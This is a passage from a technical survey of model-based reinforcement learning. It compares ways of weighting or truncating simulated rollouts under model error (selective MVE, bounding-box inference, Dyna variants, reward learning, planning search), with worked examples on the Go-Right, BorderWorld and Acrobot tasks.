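Most later methods change the rollout instead of weighting its targets. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduced MACURA, a Dyna-style method that ends a rollout when the networks in an ensemble disagree too much about the next state. Each network predicts a mean and a variance, and the agent measures how far apart the predicted distributions are. When the predicted quantity is a single number and two networks predict the same variance $v$ but means that differ by $d$, the measure equals $d^2/(8v)$. Changing the units scales $d^2$ and $v$ equally, so the measure stays the same. MACURA needed less data and performed better than earlier Dyna-style methods on a standard set of simulated robots.

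A rollout can pass every such check and still drift, because small errors add up. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents Infoprop, a method that limits both the error at each step and the accumulated error. Infoprop treats the networks' predicted variances as real noise and their disagreement as model error, and removes the disagreement from the simulated states as far as possible. On Hopper, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with at most 10 for MACURA. Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on most tasks, but learning was unstable on a humanoid robot, where Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the value networks overfitted.

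*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LucidWM, which is meant to detect state-action pairs the agent has never tried, even when the model's prediction looks confident. LucidWM trains the model to output how much evidence supports each prediction. The agent uses this output to compute a trust score between 0 and 1 for each step and multiplies the scores along the rollout, much as selective MVE multiplies its factors $\exp(-v_k/\tau)$. In a navigation test, an agent that changed course when trust fell sharply reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

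LucidWM's value targets protect the agent less than this suggests. When trust in a step is low, the target gives less weight to everything after it and relies instead on the value estimate at the state that step predicted. The error bound that Wen and colleagues prove therefore includes the full error of the first simulated step. If that step leads through a wall, the target still includes the estimated value of the far side. The score they use for choosing actions is stricter because it excludes later rewards and values once trust falls to zero.

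| Method | Signal | Main source of error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Selective MVE with learned variance | Predicted squared error | Noise and model inadequacy, without telling them apart |
| Selective MVE with ensemble variance | Disagreement about the next state | Too little data |
| STEVE | Disagreement about the value target | Too little data for the model, the rewards or the value estimates |
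| MACURA | Distance between predicted distributions | Too little data |
| Infoprop | Disagreement at each step and in total | Too little data |
| LucidWM | Learned amount of evidence | Unfamiliar states and actions |

MACURA assumes that each of its networks has enough capacity, and the theory of Infoprop assumes that the model's bias is negligible. When such an assumption fails, a learned variance can make matters worse. Suppose two networks predict 2.88 and 2.92 at the obstacle on the dry floor, where the agent really stays at 2. If both predict a variance of 0.01, MACURA's measure is 0.02. If they correctly raise the variance to 0.81, the measure falls to 0.00025. The higher variance would make a selective MVE agent give the simulated target less weight, but it makes MACURA more likely to continue the rollout, because MACURA treats the variance as noise in the environment.

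Several of these methods set their limits from data, which avoids a separate search for each task. Infoprop limits the uncertainty of a single step to the 99th percentile of the uncertainty on stored transitions, and uses the same setting for all its tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also uses a percentile, which can be as high as the largest uncertainty in the dataset, and sets no maximum rollout length. These limits adapt to the units of the signal, but they are relative, so about 99% of stored transitions pass Infoprop's limit for each state dimension even if the model is poor everywhere. A relative limit can identify the worst predictions, but it cannot show that the whole model is too inaccurate to use.

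Disagreement can also reduce the computation needed to train the model. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, used a fixed dataset to train models of walking robots on the models' own multi-step predictions, and cut each rollout short when five output layers disagreed too much. For a four-legged robot, this took 72% less rollout computation than always training on 32 steps, and the error over 160 steps fell from 0.429 to 0.389. A fixed training length of 8 steps gave the lowest error over 32 steps but the highest over 160. If the model were too small, its output layers could agree on wrong predictions, and the training rollouts would lengthen without becoming more accurate.

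Work on robots that learn from simulated video has begun to use signals other than predicted error. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) adjusts the rollout length and the share of simulated data according to how reliable the simulator is at each stage of training, and weights individual pieces of each rollout. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) filters rollouts first by progress on the task, then by how well the simulated motion matches the commanded actions. Of 3,000 rollouts in the first round, 1,114 passed the first filter and 553 passed both.

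The second filter matters because a model's errors can make a task look easier than it is. For example, a simulated rollout that passes straight through a wall appears to make excellent progress. Checking the motion against the commands can expose an error that every network in an ensemble shares, if the check does not rely on the same faulty model.

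## Measuring uncertainty in the value target instead of the state

Selective MVE weights its targets by the predicted error in the state, which can be large where it doesn't affect the value and small where it affects the value most.

Reducing a model's state error does not always improve the plans it chooses. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) had models rank the same 128 candidate plans before and after extra training, and ran every plan in a simulator to find its true outcome. In two cases, the extra training cut prediction error by 23%. On a block-pushing task, this closed half the gap between the plans chosen using the model and those that would have been chosen using the true outcomes. On a task with a cube, 80% of the choices changed, but only 13% improved and 16% got worse.

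### A hallway with a changing light

Talvitie and colleagues designed a problem called Go-Right to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. The agent starts at position 0 of a hallway and can win a prize at position 10. A step left gives a reward of 0 and a step right gives −1. A status light has intensities 0, 5 and 10. If the light is at 10 when the agent enters the prize location, the agent wins, and each further push to the right gives a reward of 3 until the agent leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, a win is worth 30 on arrival and 10.5 from the start, while the ten steps to get there reduce the return by 6.5.

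The light's next intensity depends on its last two, and it repeats a nine-step cycle: 0, 0, 5, 0, 10, 5, 5, 10, 10. Each intensity is followed equally often by 0, 5 and 10, so a model that sees only the current intensity can do no better than give all three equal chances, even though the environment has no randomness. By the earlier checks, this would count as missing state information, but here it serves as a simple stand-in for any model that cannot fit the dynamics.

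Two more lights indicate the prize. Both are off while the agent is outside the prize location and on after it wins. If the agent enters without winning, they are off at first and then flash in a fixed pattern.

The agents stored action values in a table and learned from random actions in runs of 500 steps, followed by tests of their greedy policies. For each method, Talvitie and colleagues chose the step size and temperature in a preliminary search and then ran 50 trials.

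### How one simulated step causes failure

The first models were written by hand to show the best that a model without memory could do. Both prize lights come on in one entry out of three, so the prediction with the least squared error is 1/3 for each light, which matches no real state. The value table treats any intensity below 0.5 as off, so the expectation model in effect never predicts a win.

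Plain MVE with targets of up to five transitions never learned to go right. Targets of up to two transitions did slightly better but still failed, even though they contain only one simulated step. In an update from position 8, for example, the real step leads to position 9, and the simulated step enters the prize location but never produces a win. Q-learning found a good policy without a model, and plain MVE with a perfect model did even better.

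A model that samples outcomes doesn't solve the problem if it draws each light separately, because both lights then come on with probability 1/9 instead of 1/3. If every entry has the same chance of winning and the agent steps out and back in after each failure, lowering that chance from 1/3 to 1/9 reduces the trip's value from the start from about 0.6 to about −3.4. Staying at the left end then looks better. The sampling agents also failed to learn good policies.

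### Variance in the state, then variance in the target

The predicted variance that Abbas and colleagues use for selective MVE prevents this failure but also removes the model's benefits. In Go-Right, the status light has a variance of 16.7 at every simulated step, and the two prize lights add only 0.44 on entry, where the error matters. At a temperature of 10, the highest in the search, the step into the prize location therefore has 96% of the weight of a harmless step, so the agent can trust both or neither. The search selected a temperature of 0.1, which leaves simulated steps practically no weight, and the result was essentially the same as Q-learning's.

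Another approach measures how much the model's uncertainty changes the value target. STEVE already measured uncertainty in targets, but through disagreement between models, which misses the errors they share. Talvitie and colleagues instead used the range of outcomes that a single model predicts. The agent samples $k$ rollouts from the same real transition, which give $k$ targets of each length. For each length, it uses their average as the target and their variance as the uncertainty. The one-step target uses only the real transition, so its uncertainty is zero. The agent then weights the targets with the same softmax rule as selective MVE.

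In most of the hallway, the status light barely affects the targets, so the agent can use the model there despite its constant error about the light. Near the prize, the targets vary widely, so the agent relies on real experience. This approach worked better with 40 rollouts per update than with 10.

### Ten lights instead of two

A small change to the problem exposes a flaw in target variance. Go-Right-10 is the same task but with ten prize lights, which still all come on together after a win. The model is wrong for the same reason as before, but a model that samples the lights separately now gives a win a probability of $1/3^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049.

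If a target is higher by $D$ when the rollout includes a win, and otherwise always the same, its variance is

$$p(1-p)D^2,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of a win. With $D=10$, the variance is 9.9 for two lights and 0.0017 for ten. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would reject the simulated target in the two-light version and give it 98% of full weight in the ten-light version, where the model is more misleading.

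About 90% of simulated entries in Go-Right-10 also lead to states with at least two lights on but not all ten, which never occur in the real hallway. The agent has no experience of these states, so their value estimates stay near their starting values. The sampled targets therefore agree with one another even though the agent has learned nothing about what these states are worth.

The agents that used target variance did worse than Q-learning here. More samples would help, but adding lights could always shrink the variance further. Talvitie and colleagues conclude that even the exact variance does not reliably measure the model's inadequacy. In a deterministic environment, the variance depends on how the model divides up its errors and on how often the agent has seen each outcome.

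The range of the sampled targets, from lowest to highest, depends less on these probabilities, because one win among the rollouts is enough to reveal the full difference $D$. In Go-Right, the range worked better than the variance with both 10 and 40 rollouts. In Go-Right-10, it worked better than the variance with 40 rollouts but still did worse than Q-learning, because the rollouts often missed an extreme outcome. A set of 40 rollouts includes a win 99% of the time with two lights, but only about once in 1,500 updates with ten lights.

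### Bounding-box inference, step by step

Bounding-box inference finds a range without sampling. Instead of a single simulated state, the agent keeps a box, which consists of a lowest and a highest value for each number in the state. The rollout starts at the real next state, where the lowest and highest values are equal.

At each step, the model takes a box and a set of actions, and returns bounds on the next state and the reward. The agent then finds the lowest and highest value estimates in the new box for each action, $\underline q(a)$ and $\overline q(a)$, and uses them to bound the value of acting greedily:

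$$\overline v=\max_a \overline q(a),\qquad \underline v=\max_a \underline q(a).$$

The lower bound holds because one action is worth at least $\underline v$ in every state in the box. The greedy action may differ between states in the box, so the agent keeps every action whose $\overline q(a)$ is at least $\underline v$ and continues the rollout with all of them.

The uncertainty of the $h$-step target is the distance between its upper and lower bounds. The real reward appears in both and cancels, which leaves

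$$u_h=\sum_{k=2}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\big(\overline r_{t+k}-\underline r_{t+k}\big)+\gamma^h\big(\overline v_{t+h}-\underline v_{t+h}\big).$$

The box affects only the weights. The targets themselves still come from an ordinary rollout with the expectation model.

Suppose the agent has actually moved from position 8 to 9 in Go-Right, and its greedy action is to go right. The next box has position 10, a status light between 0 and 10, and prize lights between 0 and 1. Suppose the value estimates in this box range from 12 to 30 for right and from 14 to 25 for left. The greedy value then lies between 14 and 30. The reward for the simulated step is known to be −1, so the two-step target has an uncertainty of $0.81\times16$, or about 13. At a temperature of 1, the value selected by the search for this task, the target gets almost no weight. Both actions could be greedy, so the rollout continues with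 both. The next reward could be anything from −1 to 3, which adds 3.2 to the uncertainty of the three-step target.

Further back in the hallway, the box's range for the status light is just as wide. But if the value estimates at position 4 differ by only 0.2 between intensities, a two-step target that ends there has an uncertainty of 0.16 and keeps 85% of its weight. The bounds do not depend on the probability the model assigns to a win, so adding eight lights does not change them.

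The uncertainty is also measured in units of reward, so changing an angle from radians to degrees no longer changes the weights. In the earlier wall example, a model that recorded both outcomes of a push would give each simulated target a range of at least 0.105. Any temperature below about 0.03 would then end the agent's endless pushing. This works only if the model has recorded a failed push. Without one, the box would contain only the far side of the wall, and the range could be close to zero. Talvitie and colleagues acknowledge that too little data can make the bounds wrong.

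With the hand-coded models, bounding boxes did about as well as sampled ranges in Go-Right and kept their advantage in Go-Right-10. An agent could also succeed at these tasks by overestimating the value of going right, so Talvitie and colleagues repeated them with a discount factor of 0.85. From the start, a certain win is then worth 3.9, less than the 5.4 in discounted penalties for the walk, so the best policy is to stay at the left end, which every selective agent learned to do.

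### Learned trees and networks

A learned model's bounds must account for its own errors as well as the size of the input box. A regression tree, which sorts inputs into groups called leaves and predicts one value for each, can store the lowest and highest outcomes seen in every leaf. If a box crosses a split, the agent follows both branches and takes the outermost bounds.

The networks in these experiments learned two extra outputs, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome, which makes them somewhat sensitive to probability again. The range between these percentiles reflects an obstacle that blocks one step in ten, but not one that blocks one step in thirty. A tree's stored extremes would reflect both, though in a noisy environment a single extreme outcome could permanently widen the range.

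The agent pushes a box through a network by computing each unit's bounds from the bounds of the previous layer. The general name for this technique is interval bound propagation. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, a 2025 radio-communication study, uses it to bound a network's action values when the input may be slightly wrong.

These bounds can be much too wide, because the calculation assumes that every unit can reach its extreme independently. For instance, suppose two hidden units both output $x$, which is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the calculated bounds are −1 and 1. The layer after that starts from these loose bounds and may loosen them further.

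In Go-Right with learned trees, all the selective methods beat Q-learning, and target variance did slightly better than either kind of range. The differences between the methods were clearer in Go-Right-10.

| Model in Go-Right-10 | Variance of 40 sampled targets | Range of 40 sampled targets | Bounding boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Worse than Q-learning | Worse than Q-learning | Better than Q-learning |
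| Regression trees | Failed | Failed | Better than Q-learning |
| Networks with 64 hidden units | Did well | Did well | Better than Q-learning, but by less |

Plain MVE also failed in Go-Right-10 when the learned tree received the previous state as an extra input. This gave the tree all the information it needed, but did not make it safe to plan with.

The sampling methods did well with networks because the networks made a different error. They generally failed to learn that the prize lights can come on. Their samples therefore included states with the status light at full intensity and the prize lights off, which are extremely rare on entry and had value estimates near zero. Other samples led to familiar states with high estimates. The targets varied so much that even the variance clearly indicated a problem, but a slightly different error might not have produced such a clear signal.

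Bounding boxes gained less with networks than with trees because the network's boxes were overcautious. Talvitie and colleagues compared each method's uncertainty with the uncertainty that bounding boxes gave for the hand-coded model. The network's boxes frequently overestimated it, unlike the trees' boxes. Excess caution makes the agent behave more like Q-learning, which is less risky than trusting a wrong prediction.

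### Acrobot with and without a distractor

The same methods gave less clear results on Acrobot. Talvitie and colleagues also built a variant, Distractrobot, whose state includes an extra number that takes a random value between $-4\pi$ and $4\pi$ at each step and has no effect on the task. They limited the trees to 100 leaves and the networks to 8 hidden units, and again ran 50 trials per method. The agents now acted greedily while learning instead of at random.

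| | Acrobot | Distractrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, plain MVE | Much worse than Q-learning | Much worse than Q-learning |
| Trees, selective methods | One-step variance best, others close to Q-learning | Faster than Q-learning, with target variance slightly ahead early on |
| Networks, selective methods | Target variance fast, sampled range worse than Q-learning, others close to it | Faster than Q-learning, with ranges ahead of variances |

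Bounding boxes never caused a planning failure, but they did not clearly help on plain Acrobot. The sampled range did badly on that task with neural networks, perhaps because the model gave extreme outcomes too little probability for them to appear among 40 samples.

One-step variance with trees beat every other method on Acrobot, including those that measure uncertainty in the target, and this result is unexplained. One possible cause is the step size for value updates, which the search set to 0.5 for this agent, 0.2 for Q-learning, and 0.1 or 0.2 for the other selective agents. Nobody has tested whether the difference would remain with equal step sizes.

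Step sizes also complicate the results on Distractrobot. With trees, the search chose 0.2 for every selective agent but 0.1 for Q-learning. It also used different selection rules, choosing the setting with the best final performance for Q-learning, but for each planning agent the one with the largest total improvement over Q-learning across the whole run, among settings whose final performance also beat Q-learning's. Only the rule for planning agents favours fast early learning.

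We can use the distractor to check how much this matters. A number drawn uniformly from that interval has a variance of 53. At the chosen temperature of 0.1, a simulated step with that much variance gets no weight, and the temperature chosen for networks was even lower. Unless the model predicted the distractor on a smaller scale, the agents that used one-step variance were doing plain Q-learning with a larger step size, and their lead over Q-learning would not be due to planning. Comparing ranges with variances is more informative than comparing either with Q-learning, but that comparison comes from one task and one network size.

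### Work since 2024

Bounding-box inference has no obvious direct successor, and many recent methods still measure uncertainty in the predicted state. *WIMLE* (2026) trains an ensemble of models that sample outcomes, and gives a simulated transition less weight when the predicted next states vary more. This variation includes the spread within each model, so unlike disagreement between models alone, it could reflect a misfit that all the models share, but a distractor would also increase it.

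The theory behind such methods has the same limitation. Frauenknecht and colleagues bound how much a model can overestimate returns using the largest difference between predicted and true outcome probabilities in the region where the agent trusts the model. They measure this difference on a scale from 0 to 1. In Go-Right, the status light alone contributes 2/3 at every step, even when it is practically irrelevant.

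Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM, which learns how much evidence supports each prediction, by altering a maze in two ways after training. They repainted one room and opened a wall into another. The model's uncertainty triggered an alarm in both cases, although repainting doesn't change any route. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar image may still be useful if the agent's policy also depends on the image, but it doesn't measure the error in the value target.

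Measuring uncertainty in the value target does not fix every problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a compact state from camera images. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar ones. The ensemble's disagreement fell even as the simulated movement departed from the real one, and predicted returns were too high when the familiar states had high rewards. Sampled targets would probably agree too, because the rollouts end in similar places.

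ELVIS, a planner by Du, Song and colleagues for robots that act on camera images, uses an ensemble of value estimates, as STEVE does, to make the simulated return sensitive to uncertainty about values.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) also carries bounds through learned dynamics, but for safety. It computes sets that should contain every state the system can reach. On Cartpole, the sets contained the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs. Each set has a centre and a matrix that gives its shape, which could in principle capture relationships between variables that a box ignores. Tighter sets of this kind might make value bounds less cautious. However, the test assumed that the size of the model's error was already known, and determining that size is the hard part when the model is too small.

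Even an exact range for the target can overstate the danger. Talvitie and colleagues point out that some target errors are harmless, such as one that only makes an update in the right direction somewhat larger. Lu and colleagues describe another harmless error, which shifts the predicted costs of all candidate plans equally and so cannot change which plan looks best. Before the extra training, such shifts made up between 35% and 83% of the variance in their models' cost errors. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, better choices correlated more strongly with reductions in the rest of the cost error (rank correlation 0.82) than with reductions in prediction error (0.61).

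Bounding boxes cannot make this distinction because they bound each action's value separately. If an unpredictable light raised or lowered both actions' values by 10 together, the better action would stay the same, but the target's range would be wide and the agent would reject the rollout. Lu and colleagues reduce the harmful part of the error by averaging the scores of three separately trained models, which shrinks the errors that differ between models but not the ones they share.

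## Choosing where simulated experience enters learning and planning

MVE and its selective versions all simulate forward from a real state and move that state's value towards the result. They differ only in how much weight they give each simulated target. An agent can also use the same flawed model elsewhere in learning and planning, where the harm depends on which value estimates the agent reads at simulated states and which it changes.

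### Four versions of Dyna

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee et al., 2020) describes four versions of Dyna that differ in simulation direction and update length. A forward model predicts the state that follows an action. A backward model predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. In a one-step update, the agent moves each state's value towards the reward and value of the next state. In a multi-step update, as in MVE, it bootstraps only at the end of the simulated sequence.

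| Use of the model | Where the agent reads a value | Whose value it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | The simulated next state | The real starting state, then simulated states |
| Forward, multi-step (including MVE) | The last simulated state | The real starting state |
| Backward, one-step | The real starting state, then simulated states | Simulated earlier states |
| Backward, multi-step | The real starting state | Simulated earlier states |
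| Search before each action | The last simulated state | None |

Multi-step backward Dyna was new. If the agent is really at $s_t$ and has simulated $n$ steps back to $\hat s_{t-n}$, the target for the action it took there is

$$\hat r_{t-n+1}+\gamma\hat r_{t-n+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\hat r_t+\gamma^n\max_a\hat q(s_t,a).$$

Each further step back adds a reward at the front of the sum, so the real state stays at the end. One-step updates instead move the value of $\hat s_{t-2}$ towards that of $\hat s_{t-1}$, which is itself simulated.

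### Values of states that never occur

Real experience never updates the value of an impossible state, such as one of the impossible light patterns in Go-Right. The value estimate depends instead on how the agent initialised its value function and how that function generalises. Rarely visited states have a similar problem. In their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, Aminmansour and colleagues propose that moving the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning, because the simulated states' values can be arbitrary.

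They tested it in BorderWorld, a 42 by 42 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. The model was perfect except that it predicted the agent could move into the border, and all values started at 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a state 20 steps from the goal is worth 0.826, but a step into the border appears to be worth 0.99. As in the earlier wall example, a failed attempt to enter the border does little to correct the estimate.

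In results averaged over 30 runs of 250,000 steps, the three versions that bootstrap from simulated states improved a little and then stopped improving. Maps of their values after 100,000 steps show that high values had spread from the border to the real states beside it. Multi-step backward Dyna learned to reach the goal, and so did one-step backward Dyna when it simulated only a single step and therefore always bootstrapped from a real state. In the two failing one-step versions, the border's values had fallen below 1 because these agents also update simulated states, so the error might eventually have disappeared, but too late to help.

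Aminmansour and colleagues designed BorderWorld to produce this failure, so their experiments on Cartpole, Puddleworld (a navigation task) and Catcher (a game about catching falling objects) are better evidence of how common it is. A neural network learned the model from 100,000 transitions collected by a trained agent that acted at random half the time. The value function was linear in features taken from a trained DQN. With the model fixed, multi-step backward Dyna did best on all three tasks. The other three versions of Dyna did worse than plain Q-learning on Catcher and Puddleworld, but on Cartpole only multi-step forward Dyna did worse.

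Backward Dyna with a single simulated step also did well on Cartpole and Catcher, but it did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld. Avoiding hallucinated values is therefore not enough, and part of the multi-step version's advantage probably comes from spreading rewards faster. The learning curves leave out the experience used to learn the model and the features, so they don't show how much real experience the method saves overall.

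Training the model further while the agent learned did not remove the problem. If a hallucinated value is too low, the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the model. Multi-step backward Dyna still did best on Catcher and Puddleworld. The evidence on Cartpole is mixed, because forward Dyna did well when it simulated only one step. Updating the model generally helped the forward versions more than the backward ones, and it made some of the backward ones much worse.

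### Estimates that grow without limit

Forward Dyna can also make value estimates diverge. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, prove that a standard value-learning rule is stable when the agent replays whole stored episodes uniformly, but can diverge when a model's predictions replace the stored outcomes. This happens because the states the agent updates don't match the states the model predicts.

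A version of their two-state example shows how this happens. The value estimates are $w$ in state 1 and $2w$ in state 2, all rewards are 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the correct $w$ is 0. The real environment moves to state 1 with probability 0.8 from either state, so 80% of the stored states are state 1. The model wrongly gives that move a probability of 0.5, which makes the average target $0.99\times1.5w=1.485w$. That is $0.485w$ above the estimate in state 1 and $0.515w$ below it in state 2, where the update counts double because the estimate is $2w$. The average change in $w$, per unit of step size, is

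$$0.8\times0.485w-0.2\times2\times0.515w\approx0.18w.$$

Any error in $w$ therefore grows, even though the agent never receives a reward. With the correct probability, the change is about $-0.17w$, so the error shrinks. Longer targets with less bootstrapping reduce the risk.

### What backward models leave uncorrected

Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, argue that a poor backward model damages only the value of a fictitious state. This is true if the model predicts an impossible earlier state, but it may also predict a real state that could not have led to the current one, and the update can then damage that real state's value.

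The earlier wall example is such a case. On the far side of the wall, eight steps from the goal, the agent is in a real state worth $0.99^7$, or 0.932. A backward model that cannot represent walls predicts that the agent could have got there by pushing from the near side. The agent then moves its value estimate for pushing from the near side towards $0.99\times0.932=0.923$, the same wrong value that a forward model would give. Backward simulation therefore keeps the arbitrary values of impossible states out of the estimates for real states, but those estimates can still be wrong when the model predicts impossible transitions between real states.

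When a neural network estimates values, updating the value of an impossible state also changes the values of similar real states. Aminmansour and colleagues expect this to do little harm if the network has enough capacity to fit the extra points locally, which a small value network may lack.

Backward models are also harder to learn, because the correct prediction depends on the policy. If the agent visits state $s$ with long-run frequency $d(s)$ and takes action $a$ there with probability $\pi(a|s)$, then

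$$P(s,a\,|\,s')=\frac{d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)}{d(s')}.$$

Suppose two corridors lead into the same room and the agent uses the left one nine times as often as the right. A correct backward model gives the left corridor a probability of 0.9, which becomes wrong as soon as the agent changes how often it uses each corridor. There can also be several possible previous states even when each action has only one possible outcome. If the agent moves right and ends up at a wall, it may have started one step to the left or already been at the wall. An expectation model would predict a position between the two.

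In a small world of four connected rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues found that one-step backward Dyna learned faster than forward Dyna, both with deterministic moves and when 20% of moves went in a random direction. With deterministic moves, the forward version caught up and matched replay of stored transitions after 2,000 episodes, while the backward version ended slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the backward model was still influenced by data from early policies. Both models were tables, so this comparison does not test limited capacity.

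Whether backward or forward simulation works better also depends on the shape of the environment. Chelu and colleagues built chains that narrowed from 500 states to 50 to 5, and others that widened from 5 to 50 to 500. Backward simulation helped more in the narrowing chains, where information about one state is relevant to many earlier ones. Forward simulation did better in the widening chains, where a good estimate has to average over many possible futures.

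### Rewards for impossible states

Every version of Dyna also needs rewards for its simulated transitions, but an impossible state has no true reward. Talvitie (2018) studies this problem in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, using a simple video game called Shooter. The agent receives a reward of −1 for firing a bullet, 10 for hitting a target and 20 for a bullseye. An explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit it was.

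The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to contain both the bullet and the far edge of the target, the model predicts a deformed explosion. A reward function that detects correct explosions gives the correct reward in every state that can occur, but it gives 0 for the deformed one. The planner's estimate for shooting then includes the penalty of 1 for the shot but no reward for the hit.

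Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the environment side by side, from the same state and with the same actions. The reward function then learns to predict, from each simulated state $z_t$, the reward that the agent really received in the corresponding real state $s_t$. For rollouts of $T$ steps, the average error in the action values is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big].$$

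The bound holds because both returns are discounted sums of rewards, so they cannot differ by more than the discounted sum of the differences between those rewards. It has no term for errors in the predicted states. If the reward function gives 20 for a deformed bullseye and is right elsewhere, the bound is zero even though the model predicts every explosion incorrectly. The usual bound adds a penalty for each wrong state, in proportion to the largest possible reward. Talvitie proves that the new bound is never larger than the usual one.

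The result assumes deterministic dynamics and simulated actions that do not depend on the state, such as random ones. MVE's greedy rollouts violate the second assumption because a wrong state can change the next action. The bound also covers only rewards within the rollout, so it does not limit the error from a hallucinated value at the end.

Talvitie's experiments trained the dynamics model either on real states or on states from the model's own rollouts; the second method makes long rollouts more stable. The agent chose each action by simulating 50 random 20-step rollouts for every possible action, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

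| Version of Shooter | Hand-written, correct reward function | Reward function trained on simulated states |
|---|---|---|
| Model can represent the game | Good, but slightly worse if the dynamics model trained on its own rollouts | About as good as planning with a perfect model |
| Bullseyes move in a way the model cannot predict | Failed if the dynamics model trained on real states, much better if on its own rollouts | Best results, and better than random play with either dynamics model |
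| Patch too small for the explosions | Failed with either dynamics model | About as good as a perfect model if the dynamics model trained on its own rollouts |

A reward function trained only on real states generally performed between these two. It did better than the hand-written one because it happened to generalise to some deformed images.

Part of the agent's training data came from following the optimal policy, which helped it learn. The method also can't restore information that the model has lost. If bullseyes and ordinary hits were equally common and produced the same deformed image, the best reward prediction would be 15 for both. The reward function learns to compensate for one particular model, so it needs retraining when that model changes.

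### Searching at the moment of action

An agent can also use the model only to choose its next action, not to update its value function. In this approach, called model predictive control, the agent simulates many action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, observes the real result and searches again. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method (CEM), draws random sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats.

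The search favours plans whose value the model overestimates. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its predicted value is too high, and comparing more plans makes a large overestimate more likely. If all the plans are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the top-ranked of 100 plans is overestimated by 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-ranked of 1,000 by 3.2. A model that is unbiased over all plans therefore still overestimates, on average, the one the agent chooses.

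Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, call planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They trained a network on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor, then searched for valve settings for the next 30 hours. The plan looked good in the model but broke the pressure limit in the simulator. Predicted rewards also rose well above real ones on a cheetah robot, especially when the search followed the model's gradients. On Cartpole, where the agent controls only one number, the model was accurate after a few episodes and the search did not exploit it.

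Their remedy penalises unfamiliar plans. A second network learns to remove noise from stored experience, and the size of its correction measures how unusual a simulated step is. On the cheetah, the penalty raised the average return with CEM from 10,955 to 12,967, though the standard deviations were around 3,000. Gradient-based search failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it. But the cheetah penalty was computed from single state-action pairs. At our wall, pushing from the near side is familiar, and so is being on the far side, so such a penalty would miss the false step between them. A penalty on several consecutive steps, like the one for the reactor, could detect it.

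Replanning replaces the simulated state with the real one after every action, so errors in the predicted state cannot build up from one decision to the next, but it does not correct the model. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an agent that follows a nonexistent shortcut collects the experience needed to fix the error. This works if the model can represent the true dynamics. At the wall, an agent with an inadequate model pushes, stays in the same place, replans and pushes again. Boney and colleagues note that replanning can also make the exploitation of model errors worse, because each search usually starts from the previous solution and so continues the same optimisation.

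However, the error can end when the search stops if the agent learns its values only from real transitions. Suppose it already has correct values at the wall, 0.826 for going round and 0.818 for pushing. The search may choose to push, but each failed push leaves the value of pushing at 0.818, so the agent walks round as soon as it stops searching. An agent that has stored the model's estimate of 0.923 for pushing has to unlearn it. After a failed push, the target is 0.99 times the current estimate, so with a step size of 0.1, each push lowers the estimate by only 0.1%. It takes about 111 pushes for the estimate to fall below 0.826, the value of going round.

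This separation is incomplete, because the search still determines what data the agent collects. An agent that never gets past the wall learns nothing new about the states beyond it. In the four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues used a learned model only for search and learned the values with ordinary Q-learning. Deeper search shortened the total time to complete 100 episodes, but the model was a table large enough to store every transition.

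### Longer searches and worse plans

Recent world models for planning from camera images predict compact features of future images, and search can exploit their errors too. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM on DINO-WM, a published model of this kind, in a task with two rooms joined by a door. They executed the current plan after each search round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

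The measured share of the predicted difference between two plans that was real fell from 85% after 10 rounds to 44% after 20. If the errors are independent of the true costs, this share equals $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true costs among the plans and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors. As a search discards the clearly bad plans, $\tau^2$ shrinks and the ranking depends more on the errors.

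Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and search method failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved in an earlier round. The other six failed on at most 8% of such problems. The failing plans could not be identified from the predicted distance to the goal or from measures of how unusual the predicted states were. Penalizing disagreement among five models raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 61%.

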